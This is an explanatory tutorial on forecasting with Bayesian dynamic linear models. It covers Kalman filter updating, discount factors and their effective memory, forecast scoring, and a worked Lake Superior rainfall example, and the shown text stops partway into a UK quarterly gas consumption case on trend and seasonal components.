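# Forecasting with Bayesian dynamic linear models: local trend, seasonality and time-varying regression effects

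## How a dynamic linear model turns past data into a forecast

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at successive times, usually at equal intervals, such as a lake's annual rainfall, a country's quarterly gas consumption or the number of units a shop sells each day. A dynamic linear model (DLM) is a statistical model for forecasting such a series. It represents each observation as a linear function of unobserved quantities, such as an underlying level or the effect of a price, plus random noise. These quantities can change a little from one time to the next. After each new observation, a short set of formulas updates their estimates and produces the next forecast.

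A forecast distribution gives the probability of any range of values for a future observation, given the data so far. People usually call its centre the forecast, but its spread also matters for decisions. A supermarket ordering stock for two weeks needs to know the chance that total sales will exceed the order, or the likely number of days without a sale. Berry and West (2018), in *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, answer such questions by repeatedly simulating daily sales from the joint forecast distribution of the next 14 days.

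The method is Bayesian, meaning it uses probability distributions to describe what the forecaster knows about every uncertain quantity. The prior is the distribution before an observation arrives, and the posterior is the distribution after it. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior by the probability of the observation under each possible value of the hidden quantity, then rescaling the result. The forecaster derives tomorrow's prior from today's posterior, so there is never a need to go back to the old data.

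### Why fixed coefficients fail when conditions drift

An ordinary regression models an observation Y_t using a predictor x_t as Y_t = α + βx_t + noise, with one value of α and one of β for the whole series. It gives yesterday's observation the same weight as one from ten years ago. If the true coefficients change over time, the estimates average over conditions that no longer hold.

In the simplest regression, a constant mean with no predictor, the estimate responds less to each new observation. *Dynamic Linear Models with R* (Petris, Petrone and Campagnoli, 2007) gives the example of locating an object from noisy measurements. If the object stands still, the first guess at its position has mean 1 and variance C_0 = 2, and each measurement has an error with variance V = 0.5, then Bayes' rule moves the estimate toward the nth measurement by a fraction C_0/(V + nC_0) of the gap between them.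 That fraction is 0.8 for the first measurement, 0.44 for the second and about 0.01 for the hundredth.

This is right for an object at rest, since a hundred measurements should outweigh one. But if the object jumps by 10 units after the hundredth measurement, the next measurement shifts the estimate by only 0.1. By the two-hundredth measurement, the estimate is still about 5 units off, yet its standard deviation has shrunk to 0.05 because the posterior variance depends on the number of measurements and not on their values.

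According to Petris and colleagues, regression coefficients can drift because the system itself changes, because the true relation is curved and a straight line fits it only locally, or because the model omits a variable that matters. A DLM includes this drift in the model. A forecaster could instead fit the regression only to recent data, but would then have to choose a cut-off, and each observation would count in full until it was dropped.

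### The two model equations

A DLM consists of an observation equation and an evolution equation:

Y_t = F_t'θ_t + ν_t, with ν_t ~ N(0, V_t)

θ_t = G_tθ_{t-1} + ω_t, with ω_t ~ N(0, W_t)

Y_t is the observation at time t, and the state vector θ_t lists the hidden quantities at that time. F_t lists the known weight of each hidden quantity in the observation, and F_t'θ_t is the sum of the hidden quantities after each is multiplied by its weight. The noise in a single observation, ν_t, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance V_t, the observation variance.

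The evolution equation multiplies the previous state by the matrix G_t and adds a random shock ω_t. The evolution variance W_t determines how large the shocks tend to be, and so how much uncertainty enters the state between one time and the next. All the noise terms are independent of one another, over time, and of the starting state. The forecaster gives the starting state a normal distribution with mean m_0 and variance C_0.

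When sales Y_t depend on a price x_t, the state holds a level μ_t and a price effect β_t, and F_t is (1, x_t), so the observation equation is Y_t = μ_t + β_tx_t + ν_t. If G_t is the identity matrix, each coefficient equals its previous value plus a small shock. Setting W_t to zero removes the shocks and gives an ordinary regression. Keeping the shocks but dropping the price gives the local level model, in which the underlying mean follows a random walk. Including a slope that is added to the level at each step gives a local linear trend. Larger models combine components for trend, seasonality and predictors in one state vector.

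The forecaster chooses F_t and G_t by deciding which parts the series has. The variances V_t and W_t are harder to choose. Bayes' rule can estimate V_t along with the state, and the forecast then follows a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. For W_t, the lecture slides *Time series and dynamic linear models* recommend a discount factor, a number of at most 1 that divides the state's variance at each step.

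### One cycle of updating

D_t denotes all the data up to and including time t. At time t−1, the posterior for the state given D_{t-1} is normal with mean m_{t-1} and variance C_{t-1}. One cycle updates this to the posterior at time t.

The evolution equation first carries the state forward. This gives the prior for time t, with mean and variance

a_t = G_tm_{t-1}, R_t = G_tC_{t-1}G_t' + W_t.

The added W_t is where old information loses some of its value, because the state may have moved since the last observation. The observation equation then turns the prior into a forecast distribution for Y_t, with mean and variance

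f_t = F_t'a_t, Q_t = F_t'R_tF_t + V_t.

The forecast variance Q_t thus has two sources, uncertainty about the state and noise in the single observation. Once Y_t arrives, the forecaster computes the forecast error and the gain,

e_t = Y_t − f_t, A_t = R_tF_t/Q_t,

and with them the new posterior,

m_t = a_t + A_te_t, C_t = R_t − A_tQ_tA_t'.

The new estimate is the old one, carried forward, plus the gain times the error. The gain follows from Bayes' rule. Before Y_t arrives, the state and the observation have a joint normal distribution. Their covariance is R_tF_t, since Y_t is F_t'θ_t plus independent noise. When two quantities are jointly normal and one turns out to be e_t above its mean, the expected value of the other shifts by e_t times the ratio of their covariance to the variance of the first. That ratio is the gain, A_t. Engineers know the same recursion as the Kalman filter, after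 Rudolf Kalman, who published it in 1960.

Petris and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a numerical example in which the object they are measuring starts to move after the second measurement. It moves 4.5 units per step, with random deviations of variance 0.9. The state now contains position and speed, but the speed is known exactly, so only the position needs updating.

| | t = 1 (at rest) | t = 2 (at rest) | t = 3 (moving) |
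|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast f_t (here equal to a_t) | 1.00 | 1.24 | 5.72 |
| Prior variance R_t | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| Forecast variance Q_t | 2.50 | 0.90 | 1.62 |
| Observation Y_t | 1.30 | 1.20 | 5.00 |
| Forecast error e_t | 0.30 | −0.04 | −0.72 |
| Gain A_t | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Posterior mean m_t | 1.24 | 1.22 | 5.22 |
| Posterior variance C_t | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

While the object is at rest, the gain falls from 0.80 to 0.44 and would eventually approach zero. When the object moves, the gain rises to 0.69 because the position has become less certain than the measurement. If the object keeps moving in this way, the gain settles near 0.72, so even the hundredth measurement corrects the estimate by nearly three quarters of the forecast error. The 2007 draft of the book mistakenly prints 5.568 for the last posterior mean, but its own formula gives 5.22.

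In the local level model, the update simplifies to m_t = A_tY_t + (1 − A_t)m_{t-1}, a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous estimate. Exponential smoothing, an old and popular method for forecasting sales, has the same form with a fixed weight. But it produces only point forecasts, as Petris and colleagues point out, so on its own it gives no measure of uncertainty. The DLM derives the weight from the ratio of W to V and gives a probability distribution as well as a point forecast.

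When the state has several entries, the gain has one value for each, so a single forecast error corrects them all. The size of each correction depends on the entry's uncertainty and its weight in F_t. In a week without a promotion, for instance, the promotion effect has weight zero, so its estimate changes only to the extent that its error is correlated with the error in the level.

If the variances are known, R_t, Q_t, A_t and C_t do not depend on the observed values, and a forecaster could compute them before the first observation arrives. The next forecast interval is therefore equally wide whether the last forecast was exact or missed by five standard deviations. Estimating V_t from the data partly corrects this, because large errors then raise the estimated noise. A sudden break in the series requires more, such as running several models in parallel and updating their weights. The errors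 also help check the model, because if it is right, the standardized errors e_t/√Q_t behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A long run of errors with the same sign means that the estimated level is lagging behind the series.

Missing observations need no special method. The forecaster skips the update and sets m_t = a_t and C_t = R_t, as described in Dynaris' *Mathematical Background*, the documentation of a software package for these models. Had the third measurement of the moving object failed, the estimate would have stayed at 5.72 with a variance of 1.12 instead of 0.35. The extra uncertainty widens the forecast intervals that follow until new data narrow them.

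### Forecasting further ahead

To forecast k steps ahead, the forecaster repeats the evolution step k times without any update. The calculation starts from m_t and C_t, which contain everything the data contribute to the forecast, and each repetition multiplies the mean by G and adds another W to the variance. Starting from the last column of the table, the forecast for time 4 has mean 9.72 and variance 1.75, with a 95% interval from 7.1 to 12.3. The forecast for time 5 has mean 14.22 and variance 2.65, with a 95% interval from 11.0 to 17.4.

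If a model includes predictors, forecasting k steps ahead also requires their future values, which appear in F_{t+k}. A shop knows the prices it has planned for next week, but it would have to forecast the weather or leave it out of the model.

All of this is filtering, in which the estimate for time t uses only data up to time t. Smoothing re-estimates each past state from the complete series. This gives better estimates of the past, but a fair test of forecasts must use only filtered estimates, because smoothed estimates already use the outcomes being forecast.

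### How to score the forecasts

The cases in the following sections use five scores. The mean absolute deviation (MAD), (1/n)Σ|Y_t − f_t| over n forecasts, is the average size of the error in the units of the data. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), (100/n)Σ|Y_t − f_t|/Y_t, divides each error by the outcome before averaging, so a product that sells thousands can be compared with one that sells dozens. MAPE is undefined when an outcome is zero and can become very large when one is close to zero. It also favors low forecasts, because for quantities that cannot be negative, the percentage error is at most 100% when the forecast is too low but has no limit when it is too high.

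The mean squared error (MSE), (1/n)Σ(Y_t − f_t)², gives large errors far more weight than small ones. The mean of the forecast distribution minimizes the expected squared error, and its median minimizes the expected absolute error. The mean and median are equal for a normal distribution but differ for skewed data such as small sales counts, where the best point forecast depends on the error measure. Berry and West note that consumer sales forecasting has concentrated on a few measures of this kind, which do not test the rest of the forecast distribution.

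Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated probability, and it tests the spread of a forecast. For example, 90% intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes. But very wide intervals pass this test too easily, and a forecaster can reach 90% overall while missing most outcomes in one season and none in another.

The log predictive score measures how well a forecast's centre and spread together match the outcome. It is the logarithm of the forecast density at the observed value, summed over all forecasts. For a normal forecast each term equals −½[log(2π) + log Q_t + e_t²/Q_t], and higher is better. The forecast of the third measurement in the table scores −1.32. With the same error but a forecast variance of 0.1, it would have scored −2.38, because the outcome would have been far outside the expected range. With the same error and a variance of 10, it would have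 scored −2.10, because the probability would have been spread over too wide a range.

Bayes' rule compares whole models using the sum of these terms for one-step-ahead forecasts, which familiar criteria such as AIC and BIC approximate. In *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series*, West (2019) warns against relying on this sum for every purpose, because a model that forecasts the next step well may do badly at longer horizons. West instead scores each horizon separately, using the density that the model gave to an outcome h steps earlier. The ranking of models can also change with the decision they are used for. West searched for good models of the links among the monthly returns of 30 mutual funds, once by the usual statistical score and once by the return on portfolios built from the forecasts. The second search favoured models with fewer links, but part of the difference may be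 luck, because that search picked the best of many millions of candidates on realized returns.

### Origins in commercial forecasting

The Kalman filter spread quickly among control engineers, who used it for tasks such as determining the orbits of the Voyager spacecraft. Statisticians were slower to adopt it. Petris and colleagues attribute the delay partly to its publication in engineering journals and partly to a difference in the problem. Engineers usually took the structure of their system as given, whereas someone forecasting sales has only the series and must decide what the hidden quantities are.

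The Bayesian version began in industry. In 1971 Harrison and Stevens described a short-term forecasting system designed to handle changes in trend or slope and temporary disturbances, which often disrupted conventional systems. Their system modelled these events explicitly, calculated the probability that one had just happened, and produced forecast distributions as well as single values. Their 1976 paper, "Bayesian forecasting", presented the approach to statisticians.

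Jeff Harrison left industry in 1972 to found the statistics department at the University of Warwick. Jim Smith, a former student and colleague, recalls in *In Memoriam* that Harrison promoted close contacts between statistics and industry throughout his career. Mike West joined the department in 1981. In *A Conversation with Mike West* (Lopes and Ascolani, 2025), he describes forecasting demand with the chemicals company ICI and regional revenue with IBM and other firms, and studying with market researchers how consumers responded to marketing campaigns. West wrote the first version of the group's software, BATS, in three months in 1984, in Basic on one of the department's first IBM PCs. West and Harrison's 1989 book, *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models*, grew out of this work and West's teaching. In it, they credit much of the technical development to the needs of practising forecasters.

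The main rival to the DLM was the Box-Jenkins method, which models a series through its correlations with its own past, usually after differencing to remove trends. An actuarial paper, *Forecasting* (1983), called the method rigid and of limited use, because choosing a model takes many data points and changing it takes another batch. This criticism is too strong mathematically, since any Box-Jenkins model can be rewritten as a DLM. The practical difference is that the parts of a DLM have names, such as level, slope or price effect, so a forecaster who learns something from outside the data can adjust the relevant part.

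*exdqlm* (2026), an R package that models chosen quantiles of a series instead of its mean, still sets the evolution variance with discount factors, as in West and Harrison's book.

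## Yearly rainfall at Lake Superior: a drifting level and the discount factor

Lake Superior is the largest of the North American Great Lakes, and its record of annual precipitation makes a simple first case. The series has 87 yearly totals, in inches, from 1900 to 1986. Yearly totals have no seasons, and these show no steady rise or fall. They scatter around a level of roughly 30 inches that seems to shift slowly. Petris and colleagues therefore use the local level model:

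Y_t = μ_t + ν_t, with ν_t ~ N(0, V)

μ_t = μ_{t-1} + ω_t, with ω_t ~ N(0, W)

The state is a single number, the level μ_t, and F_t and G_t both equal 1, so the updating formulas are short. The forecast f_t is last year's estimate m_{t-1}. The prior variance R_t is C_{t-1} + W, the forecast variance Q_t is R_t + V, and the gain A_t is R_t/Q_t. The posterior variance C_t is A_tV.

The model has no slope, so the point forecast is the same for every future year. The forecast variance k years ahead is C_t + kW + V.

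Petris and colleagues first estimate V and W by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that give the observed series the highest probability density. The logarithm of that density is the sum of the one-step log predictive scores, so these are the variances that would have forecast best by that score. The estimates are V = 9.465 and W = 0.121. Yearly totals therefore vary around the level with a standard deviation of about 3.1 inches, while the level changes from year to year with a standard deviation of about 0.35 inches. Because the level moves so little, the forecast standard deviation grows only from 3.3 inches one year ahead to 3.4 inches ten years ahead.

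With these variances, the standardized forecast errors pass two checks. A Shapiro-Wilk test for normality gives a p-value of 0.40, and a Ljung-Box test for correlation between errors up to 20 years apart gives 0.81. With only 87 errors, though, neither test is likely to detect a mild misfit.

The estimate of W is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.103, almost as large as the estimate, whereas the standard error of V is 1.5 on an estimate of 9.5. The yearly scatter hides most of the movement in the level, so the data give little information about how fast the level drifts.

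### Replacing W with a discount factor

Discounting avoids specifying W directly. Let P_t = G_tC_{t-1}G_t' be the variance the state would have at time t if there were no evolution noise. The forecaster picks a discount factor δ, above 0 and at most 1, and sets

R_t = P_t/δ.

Since R_t is also P_t + W_t, this choice implies

W_t = P_t(1 − δ)/δ.

With δ = 0.9, the variance of the state grows by 11% from one observation to the next. Precision is the inverse of variance, so the forecaster keeps 90% of the accumulated precision at each step. With δ = 1, W_t is zero and the level is constant. Petris and colleagues put the usual range of δ at 0.9 to 0.99.

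In the local level model, P_t equals C_{t-1}. The example here uses a related series, precipitation over the entire Great Lakes basin. R Documentation's *Annual precipitation, inches, Great Lakes, 1900-1986* lists 31.7, 29.8, 31.7 and 33.1 inches for the first four years. With δ = 0.9, V = 10 and a very large prior variance, meaning almost no prior knowledge of the level, the estimate after 1900 is the first total, m = 31.7, with variance C = 10. The next three updates are as follows.

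| | 1901 | 1902 | 1903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast f_t | 31.70 | 30.70 | 31.07 |
| Implied evolution variance W_t | 1.11 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Prior variance R_t | 11.11 | 5.85 | 4.10 |
| Forecast variance Q_t | 21.11 | 15.85 | 14.10 |
| Observation Y_t | 29.80 | 31.70 | 33.10 |
| Forecast error e_t | −1.90 | 1.00 | 2.03 |
| Gain A_t | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Posterior mean m_t | 30.70 | 31.07 | 31.66 |
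| Posterior variance C_t | 5.26 | 3.69 | 2.91 |

In 1901, R is 10/0.9 = 11.11, Q is 11.11 + 10 = 21.11, and the gain is 11.11/21.11 = 0.53. The estimate drops by 0.53 × 1.90 = 1.00 inch. Without discounting, the three gains would be 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25, the weights of an ordinary running average. The difference is small after four years but grows as the series gets longer.

### Where the gain settles

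A useful quantity here is n_t = V/C_t, the number of observations whose plain average would be as precise as the current estimate. Bayes' rule for normal distributions adds precisions, so 1/C_t = 1/R_t + 1/V. Substituting R_t = C_{t-1}/δ and multiplying by V gives

n_t = δn_{t-1} + 1.

Starting from n_1 = 1, the sequence for δ = 0.9 runs 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 and so on, because each step shrinks the old total by a tenth and adds one for the new observation. The sequence levels off at n = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9. This limit is the model's effective memory. However long the series, the estimate is no more precise than an average of ten observations.

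The other limits follow from this one. The gain equals C_t/V, or 1/n_t, so it settles at 1 − δ. The posterior variance settles at (1 − δ)V. Putting that into the formula for W_t gives

W/V → (1 − δ)²/δ,

and adding V to the prior variance gives a forecast variance of V/δ. The next forecast becomes

f_{t+1} = (1 − δ)Y_t + δf_t,

which is simple exponential smoothing with a smoothing constant of 1 − δ. Written out in full, it is a weighted average of all past observations in which each weight is δ times the weight of the observation after it.

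| Discount factor | Limit of the gain | Effective memory (observations) | Age at which an observation's weight has halved | Limit of W/V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 0.0001 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 | 13.5 | 0.0026 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.011 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 5 | 3.1 | 0.050 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.129 |

The argument also runs the other way. If V and W are constant and r = W/V, the gain K satisfies K² = r(1 − K) once it has settled, and the solution is

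K = (r/2)(√(1 + 4/r) − 1).

For Lake Superior, the maximum likelihood variances give r = 0.0128 and K = 0.107, which is the gain of a discount model with δ = 0.893. Petris and colleagues also ran a standard exponential smoothing routine on the series and got a smoothing constant of 0.097, equivalent to δ = 0.903. A forecaster can therefore arrive at a δ near 0.9 with or without estimating W. The two results are not independent, though, since both methods tune their constants to one-step forecasts of the same 87 totals.

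That figure is only modestly precise. With V fixed, lowering W by one standard error gives a gain of 0.04 and a δ of 0.96, and raising it by one standard error gives a gain of 0.14 and a δ of 0.86.

Once the gain has settled, the yearly changes satisfy Y_t − Y_{t-1} = e_t − δe_{t-1}, where the e_t are independent forecast errors. Box and Jenkins call this an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, meaning that the first differences depend on the current and previous shocks. The discount factor δ is the model's moving-average coefficient.

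### Learning the observation variance

The hand calculation took V = 10 as known. In practice the forecaster can learn V along with the level, without simulation, if every other variance is a known multiple of V. Discounting makes this easy because W_t is a fixed fraction of the state's variance, which is proportional to V.

Write φ = 1/V for the precision of an observation and give it a gamma distribution, a family of distributions on the positive numbers, with shape α_0 and rate β_0. Write the forecast variance as Vq_t, so that q_t does not depend on V. After each observation, the distribution of φ is again a gamma distribution, with

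α_t = α_{t-1} + 1/2 and β_t = β_{t-1} + e_t²/(2q_t).

So α counts observations in halves, and β accumulates squared errors, each scaled by how large the model expected it to be. The point estimate of V is S_t = β_t/α_t, and the forecast variance in use is Q_t = S_{t-1}q_t. The same update then takes the form

S_t = S_{t-1} + (S_{t-1}/2α_t)(e_t²/Q_t − 1).

The estimate rises when a squared error exceeds its forecast variance and falls when the squared error is smaller. In 1903 the error in the table was 2.03 inches and the forecast variance was 14.1, so e²/Q was 0.29. That error alone would have lowered an estimate of 10 with α = 2 to 8.6.

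Because V is now uncertain, the forecast averages normal distributions with different variances over the gamma distribution. The result is a Student t distribution centred on f_t, with 2α_{t-1} degrees of freedom. Few degrees of freedom mean heavy tails. Petris and colleagues start with α_0 = 2 and β_0 = 20, which gives 4 degrees of freedom and a prior mean for V of 20. Their first 90% interval extends 2.13 scale units either side of the forecast, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution. After 87 years there are 91 degrees of freedom and the interval extends 1.66 scale units either side, so the extra width hardly matters.

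This scheme assumes that V is the same every year. An observation variance that changes, as in the inflation case later, needs its own discount factor.

### Four discount factors on the same series

Petris and colleagues ran the model with four discount factors. Their text calls it a linear growth model, which would include a slope, but the code sets up a local level model. The first four score columns below are theirs, and the last two are derived from their variance estimates.

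| δ | MAPE | MAD (inches) | MSE | Estimated V | Forecast variance for 1987 | Log predictive score, relative to δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.77% | 3.02 | 21.54 | 12.00 | 12.1 | −6.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.46% | 2.86 | 19.92 | 9.64 | 10.7 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 9.54% | 2.87 | 20.29 | 8.94 | 11.2 | −1.3 |
| 0.7 | 9.77% | 2.94 | 20.97 | 8.36 | 11.9 | −3.8 |

A discount factor of 0.9 gives the lowest error on all three measures, and Petris and colleagues choose it. But the margins are very small. The best and worst mean absolute deviations differ by 0.16 inches, or about 4 millimetres of rain a year, and those for 0.9 and 0.8 differ by only 0.014 inches.

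The mean squared errors look too large for a model whose forecast variance is about 11 because the prior mean is 0 inches. The first forecast is therefore 0, and the error for 1900 is that year's entire rainfall. The scores and variance estimates together imply a total of about 28 inches, whose square adds about 9 to each mean squared error. Without that year, the mean squared errors would be roughly 12.5 for δ = 1 and 10.9 for δ = 0.9. The ranking stays the same because the error in 1900 does not depend on δ.

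The estimated V falls steadily as δ falls because a lower discount factor lets the level follow the data more closely, so the model attributes more of the scatter to movement in the level and less to noise. A smaller V therefore does not indicate a better model. The forecast variance, V/δ in the limit, accounts for both sources of variation and is lowest at δ = 0.9.

The log predictive score separates the models more clearly. For the local level model with a vague prior, its sum over the years 1901 to 1986 is a constant minus

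α_T log β_T + ½ log(n_T/δ^{T−1}),

with T = 87. The first term penalizes large errors. The second penalizes a model that expected large errors, and it grows as δ falls. On this score, the data are about 680 times as probable under δ = 0.9 as under a constant mean, 44 times as probable as under δ = 0.7, and less than 4 times as probable as under δ = 0.8. A constant mean is therefore a poor description of the series, even though its typical error is only 4 millimetres larger. The standard error of W gave a different impression, since zero lies little more than one standard error below the estimate. Standard errors are a poor guide here, because the likelihood of a variance close to zero is far from symmetric.

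Some of the drift may come from the rain gauges rather than the climate. About two thirds of the lake's basin lies in Canada, which had few gauges early in the century. Assel, Norton and Quinn (1998), in *Early 20th Century Lake Superior Basin Precipitation Estimates*, checked the precipitation record against the lake's outflow. Three-year averages of the two had a correlation of 0.81 from 1920 to 1990 but only 0.18 from 1880 to 1920, and before about 1910 the precipitation estimates were consistently below the outflow. When they rebuilt the early totals using the rainfall pattern of 1961 to 1990, the early correlation rose to 0.57. If the 87 totals rest on the same gauges, the level partly tracks a change in measurement. This makes little difference to next year's forecast, since the model has to follow the recorded level whatever moves it, but it would matter a great deal to someone reading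 the estimated level as a history of the climate.

### Choosing the discount factor

The scores differ so little because a wrong discount factor costs little over a fairly wide range. Suppose the true variances are V and W and the forecaster uses a constant gain A. The variance of the error in the estimated level then settles at

[(1 − A)²W + A²V] / [1 − (1 − A)²].

The W term is the squared error from lagging behind the true level and grows as the gain falls, while the V term is the squared error from reacting to noise and grows as the gain rises. Adding W + V to these two terms gives the expected squared forecast error. With the maximum likelihood variances for Lake Superior, this error is 10.6 at the ideal gain of 0.107, 10.9 at a gain of 0.2 and 11.4 at 0.3. Nearly doubling the gain from its ideal value therefore raises the squared error by only about 2%.

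A simulated example shows a larger mismatch. In a teaching script, Lopes (2026) generates 300 values from a local level model with V = 1 and W = 0.5. The script fits the last 201 in several ways, including posterior simulation and maximum likelihood, which estimate V and W, and a filter with a discount factor of 0.7. With these variances the ideal gain is 0.5, so the matching discount factor is also 0.5. A factor of 0.7 implies a W/V of 0.13, about a quarter of the true ratio. In the long run, the expected squared one-step forecast error rises only from 2.00 to 2.16, or 8%.

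A forecaster can try several discount factors and keep the one with the best predictive score. Triantafyllopoulos (2013), in *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting*, suggests choosing discount factors to maximize the likelihood. He also describes comparing two of them by their Bayes factor, the ratio of the probability densities they gave to the same observations. Computing this ratio over only the last k observations would show whether a discount factor that was best for most of the series is still best.

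Whatever the score, the forecaster should tune δ and judge the forecasts on different years. The Lake Superior table uses the same years for both, so its figure for δ = 0.9 is slightly optimistic. The bias is small with four candidates and one parameter, but it grows in larger models, which usually have separate discount factors for trend, season and regression effects. One can also avoid choosing a single value by running many in parallel and averaging their forecasts, as in the inflation case.

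Recent work in machine learning arrives at discounting without assuming anything about how the data arise. Jacobsen and Cutkosky (2024), in *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting*, study a forecaster that predicts each value from known predictors, sees the outcome and incurs a loss of half the squared error. They measure performance by regret, the forecaster's total loss minus that of a comparison forecaster. The comparison forecaster may change its coefficients at every step, so it is much harder to compete with than one fixed regression.

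Without discounting, the regret can grow in proportion to the length of the series. That happens in their example, where the targets jump from −1 to +1 halfway through. Discounting old data with a factor γ fixes this at a price. Their upper bound on the regret contains two competing terms,

ηP + N/η, with η = γ/(1 − γ).

P measures how much the comparison coefficients change over the series, judged by their losses on recent data. N is half the number of predictors times the sum of squared differences between each outcome and a guess made before it arrives. A γ near 1 makes η large, which suits stable coefficients, and a smaller γ suits coefficients that move a lot. The best compromise satisfies

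((1 − γ)/γ)² = P/N.

This is close to the local level formula, (1 − δ)²/δ = W/V. In both formulas, the ratio of change to noise sets the discount factor. If the only predictor is a constant and the advance guess is the current estimate, Jacobsen and Cutkosky's forecast is also identical to that of the discounted local level model.

The best γ depends on the whole series, including its future, so nobody can set it in advance. Jacobsen and Cutkosky prove that an algorithm can learn it as the data arrive, with regret that is the best possible up to a constant factor. With 87 rainfall totals, the constants matter, and the bound does not give a numerical value. It also covers only point forecasts, not the width of forecast intervals.

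### Is the evolution variance real?

One objection to discounting is that it makes W_t depend on what the forecaster knows. In the model equations, W is a property of the world, the variance of the yearly change in the level. Under discounting, W_t is a fixed share of the forecaster's uncertainty about the level, so it depends on how many observations have arrived and when. In the hand calculation it falls from 1.11 in 1901 to 0.41 in 1903, on its way to a limit of 0.11. The 1901 value is ten times the limit because the forecaster knew less about the level then, not because the level was more variable. Similarly, a second set of gauges would reduce W_t by making the estimate of the level more precise, but it would not make the rainfall less variable.

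When several years of data are missing, no updates reduce the variance of the level, and dividing it by δ each year makes it grow geometrically. With δ = 0.9, the variance after a 20-year gap is 8.2 times its starting value. Adding a constant W each year, fixed at its value just before the gap, would make it only 3.2 times as large. Forecasts many steps ahead have the same problem. The usual remedy is to compute W once, for the first step, and hold it fixed over the whole gap or horizon. The discount factor also depends on the time step. A memory of ten years requires δ = 0.9 for yearly data but about 0.991 for monthly data.

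For regularly spaced data, though, the distinction soon disappears. Once the gain has settled, the discounted local level model is the same as the model with a constant W equal to V(1 − δ)²/δ. For Lake Superior, a δ of 0.893 and a W of 0.121 then give the same forecasts. The discount factor is easier to choose because it has no units and has a clear meaning in terms of memory. Discounting gives up the physical variance, but the data could hardly estimate it.

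A second reply drops the idea of evolution noise altogether. Triantafyllopoulos describes power discounting, which he traces to work by Smith in 1979. The forecaster takes the posterior density of the state, raises it to the power δ and rescales it to form the next prior. For a normal density with mean m and variance C, this gives

[exp(−(θ − m)²/2C)]^δ = exp(−(θ − m)²/(2C/δ)),

a normal density with the same mean and a variance of C/δ, exactly as in the discounted local level model. In this version, discounting is a rule for how fast information goes out of date, and it makes no claim about the size of any shock. It also extends to data for which normal shocks are awkward. For a series of successes in repeated trials, the rule shrinks the accumulated counts of successes and failures by δ, apart from a small constant. The regret bounds of Jacobsen and Cutkosky support the same reading, since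 they hold whether or not a drifting state produced the data.

Neither reply helps someone who wants to know how fast the level really drifts, or whose observations come at irregular intervals. In either case, W should be a parameter with its own prior, estimated by simulation as in the unemployment example.

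## Quarterly gas consumption in Britain: trend and seasonality together

The model for rainfall at Lake Superior needed only a level. Gas consumption in Britain grew over several decades and rises every winter, so its model also needs a slope and a seasonal pattern. R Documentation's *UK Quarterly Gas Consumption* describes the series as 108 quarterly totals from 1960 to 1986, in millions of therms (a therm is about 29 kilowatt-hours). The totals range from 85 million therms in the third quarter of 1960 to 1,164 million in the first quarter of 1986.

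Li notes in *Predict Quarterly UK Gas Consumption* that the upward trend looks exponential. A DLM adds its parts together, which suits a series that grows by a fixed amount but not one that grows by a fixed percentage. Taking logarithms turns steady percentage growth into a straight line, and a winter peak that is a fixed percentage above the trend then has the same height every year. Petris (2009), in *dlm*, the guide to an R package for these models, therefore models the logarithm of consumption as a trend plus a quarterly seasonal component.

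Taking logarithms does not make the seasonal pattern constant, however. First-quarter consumption was 1.9 times third-quarter consumption in 1960 and 3.4 times in 1986, perhaps because heating took a growing share of the gas. The model therefore has to let the seasonal pattern drift as well.

### A level that grows by a slope

The local linear trend adds a slope β_t to the local level model:

μ_t = μ_{t-1} + β_{t-1} + ω_{μ,t}

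β_t = β_{t-1} + ω_{β,t}

Each quarter the level μ_t grows by the slope β_t, and both receive a random shock. The state is (μ_t, β_t), F is (1, 0), and G has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). G^k has the rows (1, k) and (0, 1), so the forecast level k quarters ahead is the current level plus k times the current slope. On the log scale, a slope of 0.02 means growth of about 2% a quarter.

A shock to the level moves the trend line up or down once, while a shock to the slope changes every later level by an amount that grows each quarter. Petris sets the variance of the level shocks to zero, which gives a smoother trend known as an integrated random walk. Petris and colleagues warn that such a trend, with only one source of movement, may adapt more slowly when the series shifts.

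With a discount factor δ for the trend, filtering amounts to fitting a straight line by least squares with weights 1, δ, δ² and so on, going back in time. The posterior variances settle at

C_μμ = (1 − δ²)V, C_μβ = (1 − δ)²V, C_ββ = (1 − δ)³V/δ,

and the gains at 1 − δ² for the level and (1 − δ)² for the slope. With δ = 0.9, these gains are 0.19 and 0.01. If consumption comes in 10% above the forecast, the estimated level rises by 1.9% and the estimated growth rate by 0.1 percentage points a quarter. Holt's method, the version of exponential smoothing for series with a trend, has the same updating formulas, but its user chooses the two constants directly.

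### Seasonal effects that sum to zero

The simplest seasonal component gives each quarter its own effect, which the model adds to the level. The online notes *State space modelling* explain that adding a constant to every seasonal effect and subtracting it from the overall mean gives exactly the same model, so the data cannot determine both the effects and the mean. The usual solution is to constrain the effects to sum to zero over a year.

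With this rule, three effects determine the fourth. The seasonal state holds the current effect γ_t and the two before it, and the evolution equation is

γ_t = −γ_{t-1} − γ_{t-2} − γ_{t-3} + ω_{γ,t}.

The seasonal component's evolution matrix G has the rows (−1, −1, −1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The first row computes the new effect, and the other two move the old effects down one place. If the shock variance W_γ is zero, the pattern repeats exactly. Otherwise the effects sum to zero only on average, and the pattern can change over the years.

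Cho and Matteson (2026) prove in *BASTION* that this rule is enough to separate the season from the trend. They compare it with a rule that penalizes only differences between an effect and its value a year earlier. With that rule, a constant can still be moved between the trend and the season, so the decomposition is not unique.

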